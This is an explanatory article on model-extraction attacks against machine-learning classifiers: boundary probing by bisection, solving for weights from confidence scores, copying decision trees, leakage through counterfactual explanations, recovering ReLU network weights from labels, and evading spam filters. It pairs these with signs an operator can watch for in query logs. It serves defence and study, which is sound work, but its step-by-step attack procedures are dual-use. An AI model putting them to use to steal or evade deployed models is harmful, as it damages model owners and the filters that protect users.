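# Decision-boundary probing in model stealing: how it works and how to detect it

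## Classifiers, decision boundaries and copying through queries

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs. Without seeing inside the model, the attacker sends inputs to a service, records the outputs, and uses the input-output pairs to work out the model's parameters or to train another model that behaves like it. The model under attack is called the target model, and many papers call the copy a substitute or surrogate.

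Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave an early demonstration on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Using their own account at BigML, a company that hosts models for customers, they trained a decision tree on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. They then copied the tree by sending 1,150 queries through the ordinary prediction interface. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

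An attacker learns far more from some queries than from others. The most useful are often near the target's decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the predicted class. Boundary probing means choosing queries on or close to that boundary.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, described by a list of numbers called features, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. It first computes a score for every class and then picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network the raw scores go by the name of logits. A function called softmax usually turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

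p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The confidence score p_i is the probability that the model assigns to class i. A model can assign a score as high as 0.99 to the wrong class.

In this invented example, a lender's model uses two features, yearly income I and existing debt D, both in thousands. The model computes z = 0.1·I − 0.2·D − 2 and returns 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) as the probability of "approve". This is logistic regression, a standard method for two classes. An applicant with a debt of 10 and an income of 90 gets z = 5 and a confidence score of 0.99 for approval. With the same debt and an income of 41, the score is 0.52, which is still an approval. At an income of 39, the score is 0.48 and the answer changes to "refuse". At exactly 40, the two classes tie at 0.5.

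If we plot every possible applicant with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the tied applicants form a straight line, I = 20 + 2D, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. With a hundred features, the line becomes a flat surface in a hundred-dimensional space. A neural network's boundary bends, and a model with many classes has a stretch of boundary wherever the regions of two classes meet.

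The loan model also shows why an attacker would query near the decision boundary. Suppose an outsider sees only the words "approve" and "refuse", and holds debt at 10. If they learn that the model approves an income of 90 and refuses an income of 10, the cut-off could be anywhere in between. If they learn that it approves 41 and refuses 39, they know the cut-off to within 2. They can narrow the gap quickly by bisection, which means repeatedly querying the midpoint between an approved income and a refused one. A further query at an income of 200 would add almost nothing, because it is far from the cut-off.

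### What a prediction service returns

Companies often keep a trained model on their own servers and let customers query it, typically for a fee per query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that customers usually send inputs and get outputs through an interface that hides the model's architecture and parameters. Each input and its output count as one query.

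Answers differ in how much they contain. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish five levels of access: the winning label alone, the label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. The lowest level is called label-only access, or "hard-label" access in many papers. Attacks are generally more effective with more access. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores along with the label. Those interfaces may have changed since, so an auditor should check what the interface in question returns today.

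How easily a customer can tell that an input is near the decision boundary depends on what the service returns. A score of 0.52 shows that the input is close to a tie, but a customer who sees only "approve" has to find a nearby input that gets "refuse", which takes extra queries. The model computes scores even when the service returns only labels, so the operator can log the top two scores for each query and see how close it came to a tie.

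### Three aims of extraction

Jagielski and colleagues separate two motives for stealing a model, which lead to different standards of success. A thief wants a working model without paying to develop it, or without paying for each prediction. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to study the copy in private and then attack the original, for instance by finding inputs that a fraud filter will wrongly let through.

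The least demanding aim is accuracy on the task, meaning that the copy gives the correct label as often as possible. This is usually enough for a thief, and a copy that avoids some of the target's mistakes is a better product. Another aim is agreement, which the papers usually call fidelity. It is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label, right or wrong. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs agreement because they want to exploit the target's mistakes.

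High accuracy does not guarantee high agreement. If the target and the copy are each right on 90% of inputs but err on different ones, they agree on only 80%. On realistic inputs, though, the two measures are often close. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) made copies of two image classifiers with 50,000 queries each, using public images and the full set of confidence scores. Against a target that was 94% accurate on a ten-class task, one copy reached 79.9% accuracy and 81.4% agreement. Against a target that was 76% accurate on a hundred-class task, the best copy reached 60.4% accuracy and 64.9% agreement. The gap between accuracy and agreement is wider for the weaker target, probably because it made more mistakes that the copy could reproduce.

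The most demanding aim is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. Recovering the exact weights would be stricter still, but for common kinds of neural network it is impossible from answers alone. Jagielski and colleagues explain that this is because multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number does not change the network's behaviour.

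An attacker who sees only labels can learn even less about the model. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that multiplying all the logits by one positive number preserves every label. In the loan example, z could be I − 2D − 20 instead. The line and every applicant's decision would stay the same, but the confidence scores would change a lot. So in the label-only case, equivalence can only mean that two models give the same labels.

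Nobody can check every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. In practice, a claim of functional equivalence is based on measured agreement over a stated set of inputs, and the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

### Measuring agreement on realistic and on random inputs

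Tramèr and colleagues used two collections of inputs, both of which remain in use. The first is a test set of real examples that are similar to the training data but that the model did not train on. The second is drawn uniformly at random from the whole feature space. They found that 10,000 random inputs were enough for a stable estimate on the models they studied.

A copy can agree with its target much more often on test pictures than on random ones. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's own training set, and the copies differed from the target only in the randomness of training. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test pictures and 60.2% of random ones. When the copies also had the same random starting weights and the same order of training data as the target, leaving only tiny variations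 in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement rose only to 93.7% and 65.7%.

Real inputs fill a very small part of the input space. A picture made of random pixels looks like television static, and no training example shows how to classify static. The target's boundary in that region is more or less accidental, and nothing in training makes a separate copy's boundary fall in the same place. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through model explanations, describes a related problem with decision trees, where a copy can agree with a tree on the test set and still miss whole branches that no test example reaches. For example, a lender's tree might have a branch for applicants with no income and very large savings. If the test set contains no such applicant, the measured agreement will be the same whether or not the copy has that branch.

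A copy can agree with the original model almost as often on random inputs as on test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network, trained on census data, by using its confidence scores to solve for its parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs and 94.3% of random ones. With 11,125 queries, agreement was above 99.9% on both.

The test-set figure shows an operator how well a copy would serve as a rival product. The random-input figure helps show whether an attacker has recovered the function itself, and *SoK* recommends reporting it whenever someone makes that claim. Neither figure is a good guide to agreement on inputs that an attacker has adjusted slightly to cross the boundary, so an operator who worries about evasion should measure that too. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, agreement on such inputs was 67.1%. *SoK* also recommends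 plotting agreement against the number of queries, since a final figure of 95% doesn't show whether the attack took 500 queries or five million.

### Where ordinary queries fall

Detecting model stealing by how close queries are to the decision boundary assumes that attackers favour queries near the boundary, and that customers who want predictions rather than a copy of the model mostly send queries that it classifies confidently.

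The first half is common in the literature. In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) rely on it for a method of proving ownership of a stolen model. They build the proof from inputs near the boundary because they expect extraction to copy the target's behaviour there. The first half holds best when the attacker sees only labels. An attacker who sees full confidence scores can recover some simple models from random inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did, without needing to probe near the boundary. A boundary detector will probably miss that attack.

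The evidence for the second half is weaker. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), which borrowed a defence from digital watermarking, drew a narrow margin around the boundaries of decision trees and measured the share of queries that fell inside it. For simulated honest users, that share never exceeded 0.2, below the alarm threshold of 0.3. But these users were held-out records from the same five small datasets that supplied the training data, so they resembled the training data by construction. Since even they could put up to a fifth of their queries in the margin, one query near the boundary is weak evidence of an attack, and a detector has to use shares and patterns across many queries.

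The normal share also depends on the task. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues scored test images by how late in training the model settled on a label for them. Many images in the ten-class task were easy by this measure, and the hundred-class task had more hard ones. On a two-dimensional map of the ten-class images, the hard ones were mostly at the edges of the clusters. This suggests that a threshold tuned on an easy task would raise too many alarms on a hard one, although hardness is not the same as distance to the boundary.

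Some perfectly ordinary customers break the assumption outright:

- **Second opinions.** Imagine a lender that settles clear applications by its own rules and sends only the doubtful ones to an outside model. Nearly all its queries may fall near the boundary, and it has no interest in a copy.
- **Unfamiliar data.** Customers' inputs may differ from the training data. *D-ADD* (2025) tested detectors on such traffic, for instance by sending one collection of handwritten digits to a model trained on another. Across its experiments, flagging individual queries for low confidence worked well only on the simple digit model.
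- **Explanations.** A refused applicant may ask what smallest change would have led to approval. The answer, called a counterfactual, lies at the boundary by definition, and a customer who checks it will query there. It can also leak a lot: Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, show that a single counterfactual can reveal an entire linear model under some measures of distance.
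- **Audits.** A fairness auditor may send pairs of applications that differ in one detail and look for a changed decision. Audits can leak the model as well, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes probes from which recovering it would be computationally hard.

In the last two cases, the answers can still be harmful even when the customer's purpose is harmless. An operator therefore has to assess the customer's intent separately from what the queries have revealed.

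### Two meanings of timing

The times at which queries arrive can provide evidence of an attack that the inputs alone do not. *RADEP* (2025), for example, describes a detector that divides the flow of queries into fixed intervals and checks for abnormal rates or unusually little variation. It combines this check with a score for uncertain predictions. The speed of an attack also depends on how fast a customer may send queries and how fast the service answers them. The 1,150 queries against the German Credit tree took 631 seconds, mostly because BigML needed about half a second to answer each one.

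A different attack measures a server's response time to infer a model's architecture rather than its decision boundary. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) used response times to estimate how many layers a network has. *Stealing the Invisible* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2024) combined them with altered images to identify which of 27 known architectures a service was running, with 88.8% accuracy and fewer than 20 queries. Limiting query rates does little against an attack that needs so few queries.

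### The order of the work

An operator should first assess exposure: what the interface returns, how many queries an account can make, and which of the three aims would do real damage if an attacker achieved it. The next step is detection within a single account, where query patterns are easiest to see. Because an attacker can spread queries across several accounts to make each look ordinary, the operator then has to link accounts that belong together. The detector needs testing on ordinary traffic, including the awkward customers described above, before anyone acts on its alarms. Response comes last because coarser answers, slower service and blocked accounts also harm honest customers when the detector is wrong.

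## Finding a boundary point and recovering simple models from it

### How much one label can reveal

In the loan example, an outsider who knows that the lender approves an income of 90 learns almost nothing by asking about 200. Information theory puts a number on "almost nothing". Its unit is the bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If an attacker expects "approve" with probability p, the label carries on average

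H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. A label that the attacker can predict with probability 0.99 carries about 0.08 bits, while one that they can predict only with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit. It takes about twelve of the predictable labels to match a single unpredictable one.

The p in this formula is the attacker's forecast, not the model's confidence score. An attacker who has already placed the cut-off between 39.99 and 40.01 knows what the model will answer at 40.5, so that query gives them no new information, even though it is close to the boundary and the model's score there is only 0.51. At the start of a search, the attacker has little idea where the cut-off is, so a query far from it can provide nearly a full bit of information. As answers come in, the set of inputs whose labels are still in doubt shrinks to a thin strip around the boundary. An efficient attacker has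 to query inside that strip, so boundary queries tend to pile up late in a search.

Suppose a model has one feature between 0 and 1 and approves everything above an unknown threshold. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so after 20 queries the interval is 1/1,048,576 wide, just under one millionth. No strategy that sees only labels can guarantee a width below one millionth in 19 queries, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 cases.

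With n queries at random positions, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is about 1/n away, so the gap between them is about 2/n. Narrowing the gap to one millionth takes roughly two million queries. Most of these are wasted, because the attacker can already predict the label of any query outside the gap. After 1,000 queries the gap is about 0.002 wide, so 998 of the next 1,000 will probably fall outside it.

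Choosing queries well does not help with every goal. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that queries constructed by the learner cannot reduce the number of examples needed for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the learner must predict well on inputs from an unknown distribution. In the threshold model, for example, twenty queries leave a gap of a millionth, but if most customers fell inside that gap, the copy could still be wrong about most of them, and only a sample of real inputs would show it. Freund and colleagues add that the known successes with constructed queries each apply to one particular class of model. An operator should likewise judge exposure by the type of model, since lines, trees and networks can each be copied by a different procedure.

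### Bisection and its trace

Suppose the attacker holds debt at 10 and knows that the lender refuses an income of 10 and approves an income of 100. The true cut-off is 40. Bisection then runs as follows, with incomes in thousands:

| Query | Income sent | Answer | Cut-off lies between | Step from previous query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | approve | 10 and 55 | |
| 2 | 32.5 | refuse | 32.5 and 55 | −22.5 |
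| 3 | 43.75 | approve | 32.5 and 43.75 | +11.25 |
| 4 | 38.125 | refuse | 38.125 and 43.75 | −5.625 |
| 5 | 40.9375 | approve | 38.125 and 40.9375 | +2.8125 |
| 6 | 39.53125 | refuse | 39.53125 and 40.9375 | −1.40625 |
| 7 | 40.234375 | approve | 39.53125 and 40.234375 | +0.703125 |

The same procedure works with any number of features. Baum and Lang (1990), in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, describe it for a pair of inputs that get different labels. The learner queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half of the segment whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the remaining segment, so 20 queries locate a boundary point to within about a millionth of the original segment's length. This holds whether the input has two features or two thousand, because the search stays on a one-dimensional segment. Even a curved boundary must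 cross the segment at least once, and if it crosses several times, bisection finds one of the crossings.

An operator can see most of this in the log without knowing anything about the model. All the queries lie on one straight line through the feature space, and in the loan example only the income changes. Each step is half as long as the one before, and goes down after "approve" and up after "refuse", so the client has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. By the end, the log contains a cluster of nearly identical inputs with both labels. The values can also look unusual, such as an income of exactly 40,234.375.

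An applicant who wants to know what salary would qualify them can leave a similar trace by manually trying 50, then 30, then 40. They'll probably stop after a few round numbers, whereas an attacker continues to a precision that no applicant needs, then starts again somewhere else. Exact halving is an unreliable sign because an attacker can cut the gap slightly unevenly and lose little information per answer. The shrinking gap is harder to disguise, because any efficient search for a boundary point has to close in on it. An attacker can pad the search with unrelated queries, but then has to send more queries in total.

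### A linear classifier from labels alone

Each boundary point gives one piece of information about the model, and a few such points are enough to recover the whole boundary of a linear classifier.

Take a model with two features, x and y, that answers "yes" when 2x + y − 2 is positive. The attacker knows that the boundary is a straight line, ax + by + c = 0, but does not know a, b or c. Bisection along the x-axis ends at (1, 0), and bisection along the line y = 1 ends at (0.5, 1). Putting these two points into the equation gives

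a + c = 0
0.5a + b + c = 0

so c = −a and b = 0.5a. The weight of x is twice the weight of y, and the line is x + 0.5y − 1 = 0. A single label away from the line, such as "no" at (0, 0), shows which side is which.

As in the loan example, the scale remains unknown, because multiplying the whole formula by a positive number changes no label.

The boundary points also need to be far apart. If each is accurate to a millionth and they are about 1 apart, the recovered line is tilted by about a millionth. If they are only a thousandth apart, the same errors can tilt it by about a thousandth. An attacker who wants precision therefore has reason to spread the searches out, and the logged queries then form several clusters in different places.

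A linear model with 100 features has 100 weights and a constant, and labels can determine everything except their scale. That leaves 100 numbers to find, which takes 100 suitably placed boundary points. At 20 queries per point, the attack needs about 2,000 queries.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a procedure of this kind for continuous features, motivated by an attacker who wants to get past a spam filter rather than sell a copy of it. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, then changes the features of the flagged input one at a time to match the other. When the label flips, the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives the sign of that weight.

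The attacker then bisects on this feature to reach the boundary and moves one unit away from it to a base point. From there the attacker searches along every other feature in turn, taking rapidly growing steps until the label flips, then bisecting to find the distance to the boundary. A short distance means a large weight. In the example above, the attacker could move from the boundary point (1, 0) to a base at (0, 0). The boundary is 1 away along x and 2 away along y, so x has twice the weight. If even a very large change in either direction doesn't flip the label, the attacker treats the weight as zero. Lowd and Meek prove that this finds every weight to within any chosen percentage, up to the common scale, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. The log would show one base input and a long series of queries that each differ from it in a single feature.

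Tramèr and colleagues later found that the procedure needed about 2,050 queries on average, and 5,650 at most, to extract two-class logistic regressions. This average doesn't confirm the estimate of 2,000 above, because their models had only about 41 parameters on average. That is roughly 50 queries per parameter, and at the same rate a model with 100 features would take about 5,000. The figure of 20 covers only the halving steps, on a segment whose ends the attacker already knows have different labels, and to a precision of a millionth of its length. Finding those ends takes more queries, as does a wider range or finer precision. The estimate of 2,000 is therefore only an order of magnitude. It isn't a safe query allowance either, because an attacker may need fewer queries to make an approximate copy that is good enough, for instance by training it on the queries from such line searches.

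### Features without a midpoint

Bisection needs features that can take intermediate values, but many models use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email.

For a linear classifier with only such features, Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. A feature with a very small weight can change the label only when the other features add up to almost exactly the threshold. Finding such a combination is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. No known method solves every case of this problem efficiently.

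This is limited reassurance for an operator, because an attacker can evade a filter without knowing its weights. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with a message that gets through and moves it step by step towards the spam they want to send. Each step undoes one word change, or replaces two changes with one, and the attacker keeps the result if it still gets through. Lowd and Meek prove that, if every word change counts equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get through.

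They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. An attacker using the 1,000 most common English words in the training data needed a median of about 25,000 queries against the first filter and 10,000 against the second. The median message had about 11% more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a feature that flipped the label (16% for the first filter and 28% for the second).

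*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends Lowd and Meek's results to a wider family of classifiers, in which one of the two classes fills a region without dents or holes. An attacker can also find a nearly optimal evasion of these classifiers with polynomially many queries and without reconstructing the boundary. The number of queries needed to copy a fraud or spam filter is therefore a poor estimate of the number needed to evade it.

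### Boundaries made of several flat pieces

The idea of recovering a model plane by plane is older than commercial prediction services. *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (Baum, 1991) applied it to small neural networks. Baum wanted a better way to train networks and suggested that a human expert could answer the queries.

In Baum's networks, each hidden unit outputs one of two values depending on which side of a plane the input is on. The output unit combines these values into a label, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces, each belonging to one hidden unit's plane. Bisection between two differently labelled inputs ends on one of these pieces. The learner collects more points on the same plane by moving a short distance away and searching back to it. With n features, n suitable points determine the plane. The learner repeats the process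 with other pairs of inputs.

Baum proved that this approach learns networks with up to four hidden units in polynomial time. Learning such networks from given examples alone is NP-hard. The guarantee does not hold for more hidden units, because several planes can pass between the same pair of inputs, and the search may keep finding planes it has already found.

The average case was much better. Baum and Lang generated random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units and searched between 10,000 pairs of inputs. In each of five trials they found at least 197 of the 200 planes, and the reconstructed networks classified at least 98% of inputs correctly.

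In another experiment, their target checked whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They found only 46 of its 200 planes and still reached 99.7% accuracy. The missing planes mattered only for strings with many more ones than zeros or the reverse, which random sampling rarely produces. Most networks in use today have a different kind of hidden unit, which bends the boundary.

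### Solving for the weights from exact scores

An attacker who sees exact confidence scores can skip the search. Anyone can turn a logistic regression's score p back into z:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Since z is just the weighted sum of the features plus a constant, each score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. If 2x + y − 2 is the z of a logistic regression, three queries are enough:

| Query (x, y) | Score returned | z |
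|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5000 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2689 | −1 |

The first row gives the constant, −2. Raising x by 1 raises z by 2, and raising y by 1 raises z by 1, so the weights are 2 and 1. This time the attacker recovers the scale as well.

A model with 100 features has 101 unknowns and takes 101 queries. The queries must be independent, so that none of the equations follows from the others, and random inputs almost always are when the features are continuous. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most for their two-class models. The copies matched the originals on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one billionth. The attack also worked on a five-class regression on census data with 530 unknowns. After 265 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.75% of random ones, and after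 530 queries it agreed on 100% of both.

The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch, so the log contains no shrinking steps and no queries that depend on earlier answers. A boundary detector will probably miss this attack too, so an operator who returns precise scores from a simple model should compare the number of queries an account can make with the model's number of parameters.

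Rounding the scores makes these equations less accurate, though, especially far from the boundary. If the service rounds to two decimals, a score of 0.50 still fixes z to within 0.02 of zero, but a score of 0.99 leaves it anywhere between 4.18 and 5.29. An attacker with rounded scores therefore has a reason to go back to querying near the boundary.

Some services also transform the features before passing them to the model. Amazon's default settings in 2016 sorted each numeric feature into bins, so the score stayed flat within a bin and jumped at its edge. Tramèr and colleagues searched each feature's range for the jumps, then solved for the weights. Copying a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. These searches converge on bin edges, which can be far from the decision boundary, so a monitor that checks only the gap between the top two classes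 could miss them. A monitor that checks for shrinking steps between queries might catch them.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether income is above 40. The results lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. On a plot of income against debt, each test splits the plane along a line parallel to one of the axes, and the leaves are rectangles. To copy the tree, an attacker needs to find the thresholds. Because each threshold applies to a single feature, they can vary one feature at a time while keeping the others fixed.

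Tramèr and colleagues illustrate their method with a tree that uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50 and queries red objects of size 0 and 100. Both land in other leaves, so the attacker uses binary search to find the thresholds in between, which are 40 and 60. The attacker then tries the other colours one by one and finds that the starting leaf contains only red objects with a size between 40 and 60. The attacker explores other leaves by starting from an input just outside each of this leaf's limits, and repeats the process until no unexplored leaves turn up. With a range of 100 and a precision of 0.001, each threshold takes about 17 queries.

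To copy a decision tree, the attacker has to tell its leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues identified each leaf by its label and confidence score, and their method made exact copies of trees in which every leaf had a different pair of these values. One such tree, for tax records, had 318 leaves and took 101,057 queries to copy. A tree for a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 different pairs. The search can miss the threshold between two leaves with the same pair, and the copy of this tree agreed with the original on only 92.5% of test inputs and 86.4% of random ones.

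BigML made the attack easier by accepting queries with features left blank. If the tree reached a question about a blank feature, it stopped and returned a prediction from that point. An attacker could start with everything blank and fill in features one at a time, uncovering the tree from the top down. That reduced the number of queries needed to 29,609 for the tax tree and from 1,722 to 1,150 for the German Credit tree. With 4,013 queries, the copy of the steak tree agreed with the original on every test input and every random input. An operator whose service accepts incomplete inputs should check what it returns for them.

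Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees that return only labels. An attacker who sees only labels cannot detect a border between two leaves that both return "approve", but doesn't need to if the goal is only to match the tree's labels. A narrow "refuse" leaf between two "approve" leaves is a harder problem, because if both ends of a search return "approve", the attacker has no sign that the "refuse" leaf exists.

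### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would alter a decision. A refused applicant who receives one learns a point on or just across the model's decision boundary, which would otherwise take about 20 queries to find.

Otto and colleagues showed that it can reveal far more for a linear model. The example lender approves applicants with an income above 20 plus twice their debt, so it refuses someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 10. If "smallest" means the shortest straight-line distance, the counterfactual is an income of 36 and a debt of 8. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the two changes, +1 and −2, are in the same ratio as the model's weights, 0.1 and −0.2. That ratio and the one boundary point determine the whole line. The same geometry holds with 100 features, where one explanation can replace about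 2,000 label queries.

The explanation depends on how the lender defines "smallest". If the lender minimises the sum of the two changes instead, the smallest change is to reduce debt by 2.5 and leave income alone. The applicant still gets a boundary point, but learns only that a unit of debt counts for more than a unit of income. In either case, the log may contain a single request for an explanation, with no shrinking gaps and no cluster of similar inputs. An operator who limits queries should therefore treat each explanation as equivalent to many queries.

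Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use counterfactuals to copy decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack starts by querying the centre of the whole input space. It then requests the counterfactual, which is the nearest input in that space with a different label. In their example, the centre of a square is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The attack cuts the square there and repeats the process inside each part. When a region contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, so the attack stops dividing it.

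The copy gives the same label as the target on every possible input. The attacker knows when it is complete because the answer "there is no counterfactual in this region" covers every input in the region. Label queries cannot show that the copy is complete, because each tests only one input and a small untested box may always remain.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The model's boundaries must be parallel to the axes, as they are for trees and forests, and the service must return the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. An interface that gives each refused applicant one explanation offers much less than this.

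The number of queries needed also varies a great deal. In the worst case, with n thresholds spread over p features, it grows in proportion to (n/p)^p, so fifty thresholds spread evenly over five features could require on the order of 100,000 queries. Khouna and colleagues copied forests of 5 to 100 trees with averages of 74 to 148 queries, but this was an easy case because the forests used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with only five features, none of them continuous. For single trees, their attack usually needed far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method, but the advantage was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with the most features.

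They also compared it with simpler attacks that train a copy on counterfactuals. Those attacks often did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of approximate counterfactuals, which do not all lie right beside the boundary. Replacing exact explanations with approximate ones could therefore weaken the Tree Reconstruction Attack but still help an attacker who trains a copy. An operator should also check whether users can attach conditions to a request, such as keeping their income within a certain range. Each condition narrows the region the service searches, which brings the interface closer to the one the guarantee assumes.

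## Recovering a neural network's weights from its labels

An attacker who sees only labels can find where a network's hidden neurons bend the decision boundary and work out the weights from those bends. In principle this recovers almost the whole network, but it takes an enormous number of queries, and most of the published experiments used information from inside the network that an outsider could not see.

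### Why the boundary bends

A hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results plus a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The neuron is on when its total is positive and off otherwise.

Take an invented network with two features, x and y, and three hidden neurons:

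h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(y)
h₃ = ReLU(−x − y)

The network outputs "yes" when the score 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2 is positive. If x and y are both positive, h₃ is off and the score is 2x + y − 2, so the boundary there is the line 2x + y = 2. If x is slightly negative and y is large, h₁ and h₃ are both off and the score is y − 2, so the boundary is the line y = 2. The two lines meet at (0, 2), where h₁ switches on or off.

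The full boundary is a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −1). One neuron switches on or off at each corner.

Larger ReLU networks behave the same way. Their neurons' on-off patterns divide the input space into regions. Within each region the network is linear, so the decision boundary is flat, and it usually bends where it crosses into the next region. In a network with 3,072 inputs, such as one for small colour pictures, each flat piece of the boundary has 3,071 dimensions.

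A neuron's critical hyperplane is the set of inputs at which its total is exactly zero. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The critical hyperplane of h₁ is the vertical line x = 0. The decision boundary bends where it meets a critical hyperplane, and each such meeting point is called a dual point. The hexagon's dual points are its six corners.

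An attacker who sees exact scores can detect a neuron's critical hyperplane anywhere along it. Suppose they hold y at 0.5 and raise x from −0.5 to 0.5. The score stays at −1.5 until x reaches 0 and then rises to −0.5, which shows that a neuron switched at x = 0. An attacker who sees only labels gets "no" for all of these inputs and can detect the neuron only where its hyperplane meets the decision boundary.

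### From two bends to a neuron's weights

The corner at (0, 2) gives the attacker one point on the critical line of h₁ but not the line's direction. The corner at (0, −2) also belongs to h₁, and the only line through both is x = 0. The neuron's total must therefore be a multiple of x, with no weight on y. The attacker can't determine the multiple from the labels but doesn't need it.

With three features, the boundary consists of flat patches and the critical hyperplane is a plane. The two meet along a straight crease, and every point on the crease is a dual point. One crease isn't enough to identify the plane, because many planes pass through the same line. A second crease at a different angle, on another part of the boundary, determines which plane it is.

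In d dimensions, the dual points around one bend form a flat face with d − 2 dimensions, one fewer than the critical hyperplane. The attacker never observes the hyperplane directly, but can compute each face as the intersection of the two flat pieces of boundary that meet there. Two distinct faces of the same neuron determine the hyperplane, and hence the neuron's weights up to a common factor, which the papers call the neuron's signature.

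### Finding a bend with label queries

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, describe a search for dual points that needs only labels:

1. Bisect between two random inputs with different labels to reach a boundary point.
2. Step away from it in a random direction and bisect again to reach another boundary point.
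3. Extend the line through these two points. It stays on the boundary as long as the piece is flat, and the place where the boundary turns away from it is a dual point.
4. Bisect once more to find the boundary again beyond the bend.

The attacker then measures the direction of the flat piece on each side of a bend. They move a tiny distance along one feature and bisect along another until they are back on the boundary. On the piece 2x + y = 2, raising x by 0.01 means lowering y by 0.02, so the coefficients are in the ratio 2 to 1. Each search gives one ratio, so with 3,072 inputs the attacker needs 3,071 searches on each side of every bend.

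This search uses most of the queries and is conspicuous in the log. It produces thousands of nearly identical inputs that differ in one or two features, and the answers to them include both labels. Because the search starts from random inputs, an image service would also receive pictures that look like static.

### Grouping the bends, finding the signs and going deeper

The attacker now has a collection of bends and doesn't know which neuron caused each one. When the input has many features, two bends from the same first-layer neuron fit into one hyperplane, while bends from different neurons almost never do. This test doesn't work in two dimensions, where each bend is a point and any two points lie on a common line. Carlini and colleagues test the dual points in pairs and group those that fit together. A million dual points make about 500 billion pairs, so this step is slow even though it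 needs no further queries.

A neuron's signature doesn't determine its sign. An attacker who has found the line x = 0 still doesn't know whether h₁ is active to its right or to its left, and the wrong choice generally gives a different network. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Carlini and colleagues instead start at a dual point and walk along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the neuron is on, its output also changes, so the totals of later neurons tend to change faster and reach zero sooner. The next bend is therefore usually closer on that side. A single comparison can be wrong, so they take a vote over many dual points. About ten are enough if the comparisons always agree. If the bend is closer on the correct side only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000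 for 99% confidence.

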